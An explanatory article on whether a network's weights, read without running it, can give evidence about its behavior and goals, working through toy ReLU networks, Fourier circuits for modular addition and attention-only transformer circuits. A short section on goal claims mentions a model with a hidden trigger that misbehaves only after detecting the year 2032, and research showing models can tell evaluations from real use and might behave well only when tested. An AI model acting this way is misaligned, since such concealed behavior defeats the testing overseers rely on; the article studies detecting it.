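# Can a Network's Weights Give Evidence About Its Behavior and Goals Without Behavioral Tests?

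## Weights, behavior and what it means for evidence to be independent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. Its designers choose the general form of the function but not the values of its many constants, which are called weights or parameters. Those values are set by training, in which a program runs the network on example inputs, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many such steps, the network may be able to translate text or recognize faces, although nobody wrote the procedure it uses.

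Most of what people know about trained networks comes from running them. Developers record a network's outputs on chosen inputs, and researchers also alter its insides, run it again and compare the results. Both methods produce behavioral evidence. But a trained network is also a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can inspect. The weights determine what the network will compute on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have in a few small cases read an algorithm from the weights and checked it by mathematics as well as by experiment. They disagree about whether such a reading is evidence in its own right or only a conjecture until somebody runs the network. The answer matters most for large AI systems, where people would like to know a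 system's goals as well as how it has behaved so far.

### A network with two hidden units

A very small example is enough to show the difference. The network takes one number, x, and returns one number. Between input and output sits a "hidden" layer of two units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and then applies a function called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative number with 0:

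ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The output is a weighted sum of what the two units produce. Suppose that training has arrived at hidden weights of 1 and −1, and output weights of 1 and −1. The network then computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

On the input 3, the first unit produces 3 and the second produces 0, so the output is 3. On the input −2, the units produce 0 and 2, so the output is 0 − 2 = −2. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Weights stay the same once training ends, while activations exist only when somebody runs the network and change with the input, so recording them requires choosing inputs.

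The two runs suggest that the network returns its input unchanged, and we can prove from the weights that it does so for every real number x. If x is zero or positive, the second term is zero and the first equals x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is −(−x), which equals x.

No finite list of tests can by itself establish that a network computes f(x) = x for every input. A tester who treats the network as a closed box and finds f(x) = x at a million points cannot rule out that the output leaves the line between two of them, since a few extra ReLU units are enough to make it do so. If the tester knows that a ReLU network has only two hidden units and no added constants, one test at 1 and another at −1 fix its output everywhere, because such a network can bend only at 0. But that knowledge comes from looking inside the network.

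Tests can also be conclusive when there are few enough possible inputs to run them all, which is called brute force. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) could use brute force on a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, because it has only about 16.8 million possible inputs. A language model that accepts pages of text has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

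The same network has 64 outputs, one for each whole number it could give as its answer. Each output is a score, called a logit, and the number with the highest score is the answer. Language models also produce logits, one for every word or word fragment in their vocabulary. To claim that a network of this kind answers correctly is therefore to claim that the correct answer has the largest logit, which can be true even if the logits don't follow a neat pattern.

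### A unit that tests can miss

Now add a third hidden unit to the small network:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1000 × ReLU(x − 99.9)

The −99.9 is a constant that the unit adds to its input before applying ReLU, and such constants count as weights. For inputs up to 99.9, the new unit produces 0 and nothing changes. Above 99.9, the output moves away from the input very quickly.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
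|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 99.95 | 99.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 149.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 200 |

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The third unit is active on 0.1% of them. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, of never activating it. For a 95% chance of activating it at least once, the tester needs about 3,000 draws. The average output does not help much, because the unit raises it only from 50 to 50.05, while an average over 1,000 random runs is typically off by about 0.9.

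If the threshold were 99.9999 instead of 99.9, the tester would need about 3 million draws for the same 95% chance. The change makes no difference to someone reading the weights, because the formula contains a unit with an output weight of 1000 and a constant that gives the point at which the unit switches on. The reader can also calculate the 0.05 from the weights without running the network, using a one-line integral over the range where the unit is active.

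A fault that is rare on one set of inputs can occur on every input in another. If the network later receives inputs around 200, the third unit is active every time and the output is about 100,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies outputs too rare for random sampling to find. One reason for studying them is that a change in the inputs can make the worst cases much more likely.

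The odd unit in this example is easy to spot because there are only three units. Large networks have billions of weights, and a single unit in them often responds to several different kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*), so a rare fault may not be in one visible place. Even in the three-unit example, inspection would not show whether x is a temperature or a price, because nothing in the weights determines this.

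### Why this matters for claims about goals

A goal claim is a statement about which outcomes a system tends to bring about, including in situations where nobody has tested it. For example, saying that a chess program aims to win implies that it will look for winning moves even in positions it has never encountered. Past wins support this claim but don't prove it, just as checking that f(x) = x for some values of x doesn't prove it for every x.

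*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This model is like the third unit, with a date in place of a threshold. Ordinary tests would find nothing wrong unless a tester happened to imitate the trigger.

Behavioral tests are harder to interpret for language models than for the ReLU network, because language models can pick up signs that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. The models rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time. This does not show that models behave differently when tested, but it means that a model might behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, and more tests of the same kind may not rule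 that out. Weights are appealing as evidence about goals largely because they are the same in tests and in real use. So far this advantage is mostly theoretical, since researchers would still have to find the relevant structure in the weights and know what it refers to.

### Independence in discovery, in justification and in data

Calling evidence from weights "independent" of behavior can mean several things, and evidence from the same study may be independent in one sense but not in another.

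Independence can concern discovery, or how somebody came to the hypothesis. An account is independent in this sense if nobody ran the network to arrive at it. Few accounts would meet this standard, because researchers usually know which task they trained a network on and how well it performs before they look at its weights, and this is already behavioral knowledge. Gross and colleagues worked out how their network finds the largest number partly by examining its weight matrices, and partly by setting one component to zero and confirming that accuracy hardly changed. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), philosophers have stressed that behavioral data are indispensable for forming a plausible first sketch of a mechanism.

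How a hypothesis arose is separate from what makes it credible. Philosophers of science call the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification, terms often associated with Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the usual reading separates conceiving a theory from assessing its support, but does not require one to be finished before the other begins.

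Someone studying the small network might try three inputs, guess that f(x) = x, and then prove it by working through the positive and negative cases. They would have discovered the result through behavior, but the proof does not depend on the three runs. A researcher may also notice a pattern in the weights first and then rely entirely on experiments to show that the pattern does what it appears to do.

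Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same separation in *Evaluating Explanations* when they discuss compact proofs, which establish a bound on a network's accuracy with less work than running every input. They treat these proofs as a way to evaluate explanations that researchers reached by other methods. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues fit this description. Each rests on a theorem about all networks of a given design and a calculation with one network's weights, regardless of which experiments first suggested the explanation.

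How a researcher finds a pattern still matters, though. A researcher who looks through hundreds of patterns in a set of weights and reports the one that resembles a familiar algorithm has weaker evidence than the resemblance suggests, because some resemblance was likely to turn up. If the researcher then proves that the network computes the same function as the algorithm, the length of the search does not weaken that result.

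Independence can also concern the data a method uses, because some methods involve no test in the ordinary sense but still depend on a collection of inputs. One common way to describe part of a network is to gather the inputs on which that part is most active and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-workers, who showed people such examples for directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model. People gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. A description made this way depends on both the network and the data set, so it would be a mistake to present it as read from the weights.

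Any claim that a behavior is rare, typical or average has a milder, easily overlooked form of dependence, because it depends on which inputs the network receives. The weights alone establish that the third unit switches on above 99.9, but the claim that it is active 0.1% of the time also assumes inputs spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, the unit would be active about 90% of the time. Neither figure requires running the network, but both require a description of the inputs, which has to come from outside the network.

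Weights are not independent of behavior in their origin, since training shaped them by rewarding some outputs over others. But their origin doesn't affect what we can prove from them. If someone typed 1, −1, 1 and −1 into the small network by hand, the proof that it returns its input would be the same.

### Proof, estimation and testing

Researchers who treat weights as evidence disagree mainly about how to justify a reading of them. Gross and colleagues use a reading to prove a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, and they take a tighter guarantee as a sign of a more faithful reading. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety theory group, proposes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* to calculate a network's average behavior from its weights and a formal description of its inputs, without proof or sampling. Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a network's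 parts as a hypothesis that researchers should accept only after checking that it predicts the network's behavior well.

These positions would lead to much the same conclusion about the three-unit network, since the proof is short, the estimate is exact and a single run at x = 100 confirms both. Their conclusions diverge as networks grow. The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. The center's own estimates so far beat sampling mainly in wide, untrained networks with random weights. Sharkey and colleagues are cautious because several convincing interpretations in the field later turned out to be false.

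## The case for reading algorithms from weights: modular addition

The strongest case that people can read an algorithm from trained weights comes from a small task, modular addition. Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The clock can have any number of hours, and that number is called the modulus.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out in detail how one of them does it. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. The one they analyzed takes three symbols, a, b and "=", and produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. An embedding matrix first turns a and b each into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then copy information from the positions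 of a and b to the position of the equals sign. A hidden layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and a final set of weights turns their outputs into logits.

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network was trained on 30% of them. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer almost all the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. With so few pairs, researchers can establish that the finished network adds correctly by testing every one. They study the weights because these may reveal how it adds.

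### Adding by rotation

The embedding matrix holds 128 values for each number from 0 to 112. We can plot any one of those values against the numbers and use the Fourier transform to break the resulting curve into waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles between 0 and 113, and there are 56 different frequencies. A random matrix would contain all of them in similar amounts. Nanda and colleagues found only six of appreciable size in the trained embedding.

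This means that the network represents a number a mostly by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few values of w = 2πk/113. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa, like the tip of a clock hand. To add a and b, the network has to add their angles, and two textbook identities do this:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

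The right-hand sides contain products, which a plain matrix multiplication of the embeddings cannot produce. An attention head can produce some of them, because it multiplies what it copies by an attention weight. In this network both factors contain waves in a or b, so the result includes terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The ReLU layer produces the remaining products.

The last step scores every candidate answer c:

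cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b on the clock.

On a 12-hour clock, adding a = 8 and b = 6 gives 2. At frequency 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The identities give cos(w(a+b)) = 0.5 and sin(w(a+b)) = 0.866, the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The neighboring answer 3, at 90°, scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.866, only 0.134 less than the correct answer.

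At frequency 5, each hour is 150° instead of 30°, which moves neighboring answers far apart on the circle. Adding the two scores gives:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

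The correct answer now leads the best wrong answer by 1.0. Part of the gain comes from adding two scores, but even their average has a margin of 0.5, almost four times the original.

The same problem arises in the trained network, which has a larger clock and uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but frequency 35 gives it −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores high on both of those frequencies, but below −0.5 on frequency 52.

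A larger margin matters because training continues to reward a wider gap between the logits even after the network answers correctly, but a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, keeps the network from widening the gap just by scaling up its weights. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other. Nanda and colleagues trained four further networks from different random starting weights and found three or four frequencies in each.

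### What came from the weights and what came from runs

Nanda and colleagues supported their account with all the kinds of evidence available to them. The table separates the main items.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | Available without running the network? |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding has only 6 sizable frequencies out of 56 | Weights | Yes |
| The map from hidden units to logits consists of sines and cosines at 5 of those frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of its size | Weights | Yes |
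| Each head's attention scores follow a wave of one frequency (92% to 99% of variance) | Weights | Yes |
| The hidden units supply cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) to that map (93% to 98% of variance) | Activations | No |
| 433 of the 512 hidden units mostly follow a simple formula in one frequency | Activations | No |
| The logits are close to a weighted sum of five terms cos(w(a+b−c)) (95% of variance) | Activations | No |
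| Replacing those 433 units by their formulas leaves accuracy unchanged | Ablation | No |
| Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits makes performance clearly worse | Ablation | No |
| Removing everything except the five frequencies makes performance better | Ablation | No |

The evidence from the weights is strong on its own. If the output map's five frequencies were chosen at random from the 56, the probability that all five would be among the embedding's six would be about 1 in 640,000. The attention scores, which the researchers calculated from other matrices, use frequencies from the same set. Someone with only the weights could therefore conclude that numbers enter the network as points on circles and that the output map compares points on the same circles.

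This reader would lack the middle of the algorithm, where the ReLU layer produces cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The table has no evidence from the weights for this step. Nanda and colleagues established it by running the network on every input pair and examining the activations. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that this left the ReLU layer itself a black box, and they tried to explain it themselves.

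The output map limits what the layer could be doing. Because the map contains only five frequencies, the logits must form a sum of five waves across the candidate answers. If the network answers correctly, those waves must add up to a peak at a+b. But that premise is a claim about behavior, and more than one mechanism could produce such a peak, including the rival "pizza" algorithm. A person could calculate the layer's output for all 12,769 pairs by hand, but that would be a slow way of running the network.

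Even interpreting the output map relies partly on an experiment. The network has a second route to the logits that skips the hidden layer, and Nanda and colleagues ignored it because removing it did not change accuracy. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a setting where such a check is impossible, because a language model receives the weights as text and cannot run the network they describe.

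The weights are not always this easy to read. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, instead of weight decay. The networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 answered more than 99.95% of the test pairs correctly, and five or more cosine terms still explained 86% to 89% of the variance in their logits. But their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, so for these networks the activations give better evidence of the algorithm than the weights do.

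### The same frequencies in a recurrent network

If the circular pattern appeared only in transformers, it might be a product of their attention heads. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network without attention on the same task. The network reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state of 256 numbers from each symbol to the next.

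The same six frequencies dominated the network's embedding, hidden states and output matrix, although nothing in the design forced these parts to share frequencies. The output matrix had 12 important components, which formed six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency. The rotation algorithm requires such pairs because it uses one sine and one cosine for each frequency. Rangamani arrived at the number 12 by removing components and measuring accuracy, but used the weights to match the pairs to frequencies. The final hidden state also contained cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with an error below 2% at each frequency.

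Ablation tests can mislead when a network has spare capacity. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so a tester who removed them one at a time might conclude that none mattered. As the clock example shows, losing a frequency can narrow the margin without changing which answer is ahead. But removing three together reduced accuracy to 87.3%, removing four reduced it to 28.3%, and removing all six reduced it to 0.885%, the level of guessing. The weights contain all six frequencies whether or not the network needs them all.

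Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, found a few dominant frequencies, though with more noise, even in a transformer whose inner weights could only be −1 or +1. Li left open exactly which algorithm that network had learned, because several algorithms for modular addition use the same kind of waves.

### Weights derived from theory

So far the evidence has started from a trained network. It is also possible to start from the task and work out which weights would solve it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a simpler network that has one hidden layer, no attention, and units that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each hidden unit has a frequency and three phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves sideways. Its weights are:

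- cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number
- cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number
- cos(wc + φ₃) for each candidate answer

The unit adds the first two values and squares the sum. Squaring produces the product 2cos(wa + φ₁)cos(wb + φ₂), which equals

cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

The first term is a wave in a+b, which is what the algorithm needs. Multiplying it by the output weight gives, among other terms, half of cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Gromov set φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ so that the phases cancel, leaving cos(w(a+b−c)), the same score the transformer uses. Every other term keeps a phase that varies at random from unit to unit, so with enough units these terms nearly cancel each other.

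Gromov then trained networks of this design and found weights close to the formula. The weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero in most units. A measure of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which can be computed without running the network, rose from the start of training and rose faster around grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar delay in their transformer, where the rotation algorithm grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. However, they tracked most of this growth by ablation, which requires running the network.

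Gromov's formula shows that such weights would work, but not why training should produce them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived them from the margin, which is the smallest gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one over all input pairs. They asked which weights of a fixed total size make this margin as large as possible. Earlier theory had shown that the best solutions to a training problem approach this maximum as the penalty on large weights becomes very small.

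The central step in their proof shows that a hidden unit with weights of limited size contributes most to the average margin when it uses only one frequency. Averaged over all inputs, the unit's contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the unit's three sets of weights. The size limit applies to the squares of those strengths. If a unit at the limit uses one frequency and contributes 1, dividing the squared strength equally between two frequencies reduces each strength to 0.707 of its former value. Each product of three strengths then falls to 0.354, so the two frequencies together contribute only 0.707.

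Morwani and colleagues proved that, in a network with at least 4(p−1) hidden units for a prime modulus p, every maximum-margin solution has units of this kind. In these solutions, the phases satisfy Gromov's condition, and every possible frequency appears in at least one unit. They also constructed weights that solve the task but are not concentrated on a few frequencies, and these have a smaller margin.

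### What a predicted pattern adds

Theory predicts the waves in advance, including details such as the relation between their phases, which makes them harder to dismiss as a pattern that somebody happened to find after a long search. Without this guidance, a reader can analyze the right weights in the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 seems to use almost every frequency when analyzed with the Fourier transform that suits addition, but only a few with the one that suits multiplication. Multiplication becomes addition when we write each number as a power of some base. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents.

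However, Morwani and colleagues set out to explain waves that Nanda and colleagues had already reported, so the prediction was not blind. Their theorem also doesn't cover the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used five frequencies. The theorem requires all 56, and it applies to networks with squaring units and a particular penalty on weight size. Trained networks that met these conditions approached the predicted margin, and almost all the strength of each unit's input weights was in one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, the typical share was about 90%.

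The pattern can fail outside those conditions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with just one hidden unit doesn't always lead to a single frequency. Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't determine which unit will use which frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each unit's frequency to the random initial weights, so finding out still requires looking at the trained network.

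Yip and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that Gromov showed only that the trained weights roughly have the predicted form, and that much more work would be needed to establish that the network uses the stated algorithm. This understates Gromov's evidence a little, since Gromov also checked the phases, but the logic is sound. The formula computes modular addition and the trained weights resemble it, but the part of the weights that doesn't match could still affect the answers.

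In Gromov's experiments, trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needed, so at those sizes they answered correctly on pairs where the formula fails. Gromov attributes this to training, which adjusts the phases to cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases can. The trained network still recognizably uses the formula's waves, but the cancellation of random phases does not explain all of its success.

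ReLU networks provide a clearer example. Gromov observed that the cosine weights also work with ReLU but had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of hidden units grows. But *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that the input weights of trained ReLU networks tend toward square waves, which jump between two levels instead of curving like a cosine. In hand-built ReLU networks, square waves gave higher accuracy than cosines. So proving that cosine weights can do the task did not guarantee that training would produce them.

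## Reading attention-only transformers from their weight matrices

The ReLU layer was the step in the modular addition network that nobody read from the weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small language models without such layers, which are usually called MLP layers. With only attention heads left, the weights multiply out into tables whose rows and columns are words.

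### Two tables for each head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. The vocabulary here has about 50,000 tokens. At each position, the model keeps a running total called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, given by the matrix W_E, and every layer adds its output to it. An unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final total into logits.

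Each attention head has four matrices. W_Q turns the residual stream at the current position into a query. W_K and W_V turn the residual stream at that position and each earlier one into a key and a value. The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds the products to get a score for each position. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

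In a model with one layer, the head receives plain embeddings. If t is a column with a 1 for the token in question and 0 for every other token, its embedding is W_E t. The score for attending from position i to position j is then

(W_Q W_E t_i)ᵀ (W_K W_E t_j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j

The matrix in the last bracket contains only weights. It gives a score for every pair of current token and earlier token, and it is called the QK matrix or QK circuit. A second product, the OV matrix, gives the effect of attending to a token on every logit:

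W_U W_O W_V W_E

The model's complete output at position i is

logits = W_U W_E t_i + Σ A_ij (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j

The sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i, and A_ij is the attention weight. The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads. These formulas leave out positional information, which the models add just before computing queries and keys. A few heads use this information to attend mainly to the current or previous token.

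### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and the residual stream has two numbers. The embeddings are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and the unembedding uses the same three vectors. A single head has these weights:

- query = −2 × the first number
- key = 2 × the second number
- value = the second number
- output = add 3 × the averaged value to the second number

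It is hard to tell from this list what the head does. Multiplying the weights by the embeddings makes it clear. The query for C is 2 and the key for B is 2, so C attends to B with a score of 4. The full QK matrix is:

| Current token | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The OV matrix has only one entry that isn't zero:

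| Token attended to | Effect on A's logit | Effect on B's logit | Effect on C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the current token is C, the head attends to B, which raises the logit of B. We found this copying rule without choosing an input text.

The model's output on the text A B C matches this. The attention scores are 0, 4 and 0, so B gets an attention weight of 0.965 and the head adds 2.89 to B's logit. The direct path adds −1 to A's logit, 0 to B's and 1 to C's. The model therefore outputs B, but it would output C without the head.

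The products are also more stable than the individual weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, and every matrix connected to it, would not change the model's behavior. The rotation would change most individual weights but leave the two tables the same.

However, we can't predict the output from one pair of entries, because each token's attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens in the text. If the text contains one B and 200 other tokens that all score 0, B's attention weight drops to 0.21. The head then adds only 0.64 to B's logit, and the model outputs C. Suppose there is also a fourth token, D, which scores 10 when the current token is C but has no effect on any logit. A single D in the text would reduce B's attention weight to about 0.002, leaving the head with almost no effect on the output. Someone who looked only for large OV entries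 would miss this. The tables still contain everything needed to calculate the output for a given text, but the calculation has to include every token in it.

### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

In a model with no layers, only the direct path W_U W_E remains. The model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token in its training text. This follows from the model's form and needs no test, although checking how closely a trained W_U W_E table matches English would require counting word pairs in text.

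Larger models still have the direct path, which can cover pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that no general grammatical rule predicts. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that full language models contain small sets of weights that are enough for basic next-token prediction. Removing them badly damages the model's performance, but this evidence comes from ablation rather than from reading the weights.

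One-layer models add what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. In their example "keep … in mind", the QK matrix makes "in" attend back to "keep", and the OV matrix makes "keep" raise the logit of "mind". The researchers found such patterns by searching the two matrices for large entries, without running the models on text.

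Elhage and colleagues' knowledge of text still helped them interpret the entries. One skip-trigram links "Israel" and "K" to "nes", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. The researchers suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine to see how it completes them.

Elhage and colleagues also used the matrices to predict errors. If one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", then "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The same head must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which a tester would have little reason to try. But the direct path could cancel the error by making "bay" less likely after "in", so the full model may not make it. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much such errors worsened the model's predictions.

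### Detecting copying

Most of the large entries they looked at involved copying, where attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. To detect copying without reading billions of entries, they used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies it. In an OV matrix, a positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

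By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree. Elhage and colleagues checked this result by looking through the matrices, so both the result and the check came from the weights.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider this OV matrix for two tokens:

| Token attended to | Effect on first token's logit | Effect on second token's logit |
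|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 3 |
| Second | −2 | 4 |

A matrix for two tokens can have positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. The diagonal entries, −1 and 4, are the tokens' effects on their own logits. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of these entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

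### Induction heads

With two layers, one head can use what another has written. The most important case that Elhage and colleagues found is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again:

1. At the position of B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds information about A to the residual stream.
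2. A head in the second layer computes its key at that position partly from this information, so the key for B's position now matches A.
3. When A appears again, its query matches that key. The second head attends to B and raises the logit of B.

The weights for the second step also form a table of tokens against tokens. Writing 1 and 2 for the first and second head, it is

W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K)₂ (W_O W_V)₁ W_E

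If the account is right, this matrix should match tokens with themselves, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. The eigenvalues of the second head's OV matrix should also be mostly positive, because that head copies. Both predictions held for all the induction heads in the model. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads because the product above was unusually large, and they considered whether this made the test circular. But a large product could as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

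This is the first part of the study that also relied on running the model. The researchers looked at where the heads attended in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The patterns suggested what the heads did, but the text was too short to be convincing. They then used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also ran the model with some paths removed and found that chains in which one head copies what another has copied made little difference to its performance.

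The reading from the weights later needed correction because a bug in the team's software had produced wrong values for how strongly the heads were connected. The corrected values confirmed the link to the previous-token head, but showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The runs on random tokens were unlikely to reveal this, since induction heads can continue a repeated sequence with or without the additional connection.

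### Where the method stops working

The method works because every row and column of each matrix stands for a token, as they stood for numbers in modular addition. Everything between the tokens at either end of a path is linear except softmax, so the matrices along each path multiply into one. The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has the same form, which makes short proofs about it possible.

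Weight matrices can't simply be multiplied together across an MLP layer, because its activation function isn't linear. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many attention heads read from them or write to them, so Elhage and colleagues expected their method to account for less than the remaining third. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes researchers still multiplying the OV matrices of larger models by the embedding and unembedding. Some first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer. For a head deep inside a model, the resulting table is an approximation, because the head's real input includes what earlier layers have added.

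Layer normalization causes a milder problem. It rescales the residual stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the input. In a one-layer model, we can rescale every embedding in advance, and the final rescaling multiplies all the logits at a position by the same factor. In deeper models, the rescaling in later layers depends on the outputs of earlier ones, so we can't determine the relative strength of different paths from the weights alone.

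The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer and fixed attention weights, a two-layer model has 13² = 169 paths from input to logits, and a 12-layer model has about 23 trillion. Heads also don't necessarily have separate functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits attention weights into simpler parts, found that most heads in one layer were at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token.

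Even a one-layer model is too large to read in full. A single OV matrix for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so people inspect the largest and rely on summaries such as eigenvalues for the rest. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of these models to knowing how to query a large database without knowing everything in it.

### Labels for a model that processes images

A model that takes images has no vocabulary to label its inputs. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) found another source of labels for CLIP, a model that places matching images and captions close together in a shared space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they call their method data-free because it labels the weights without using any images.

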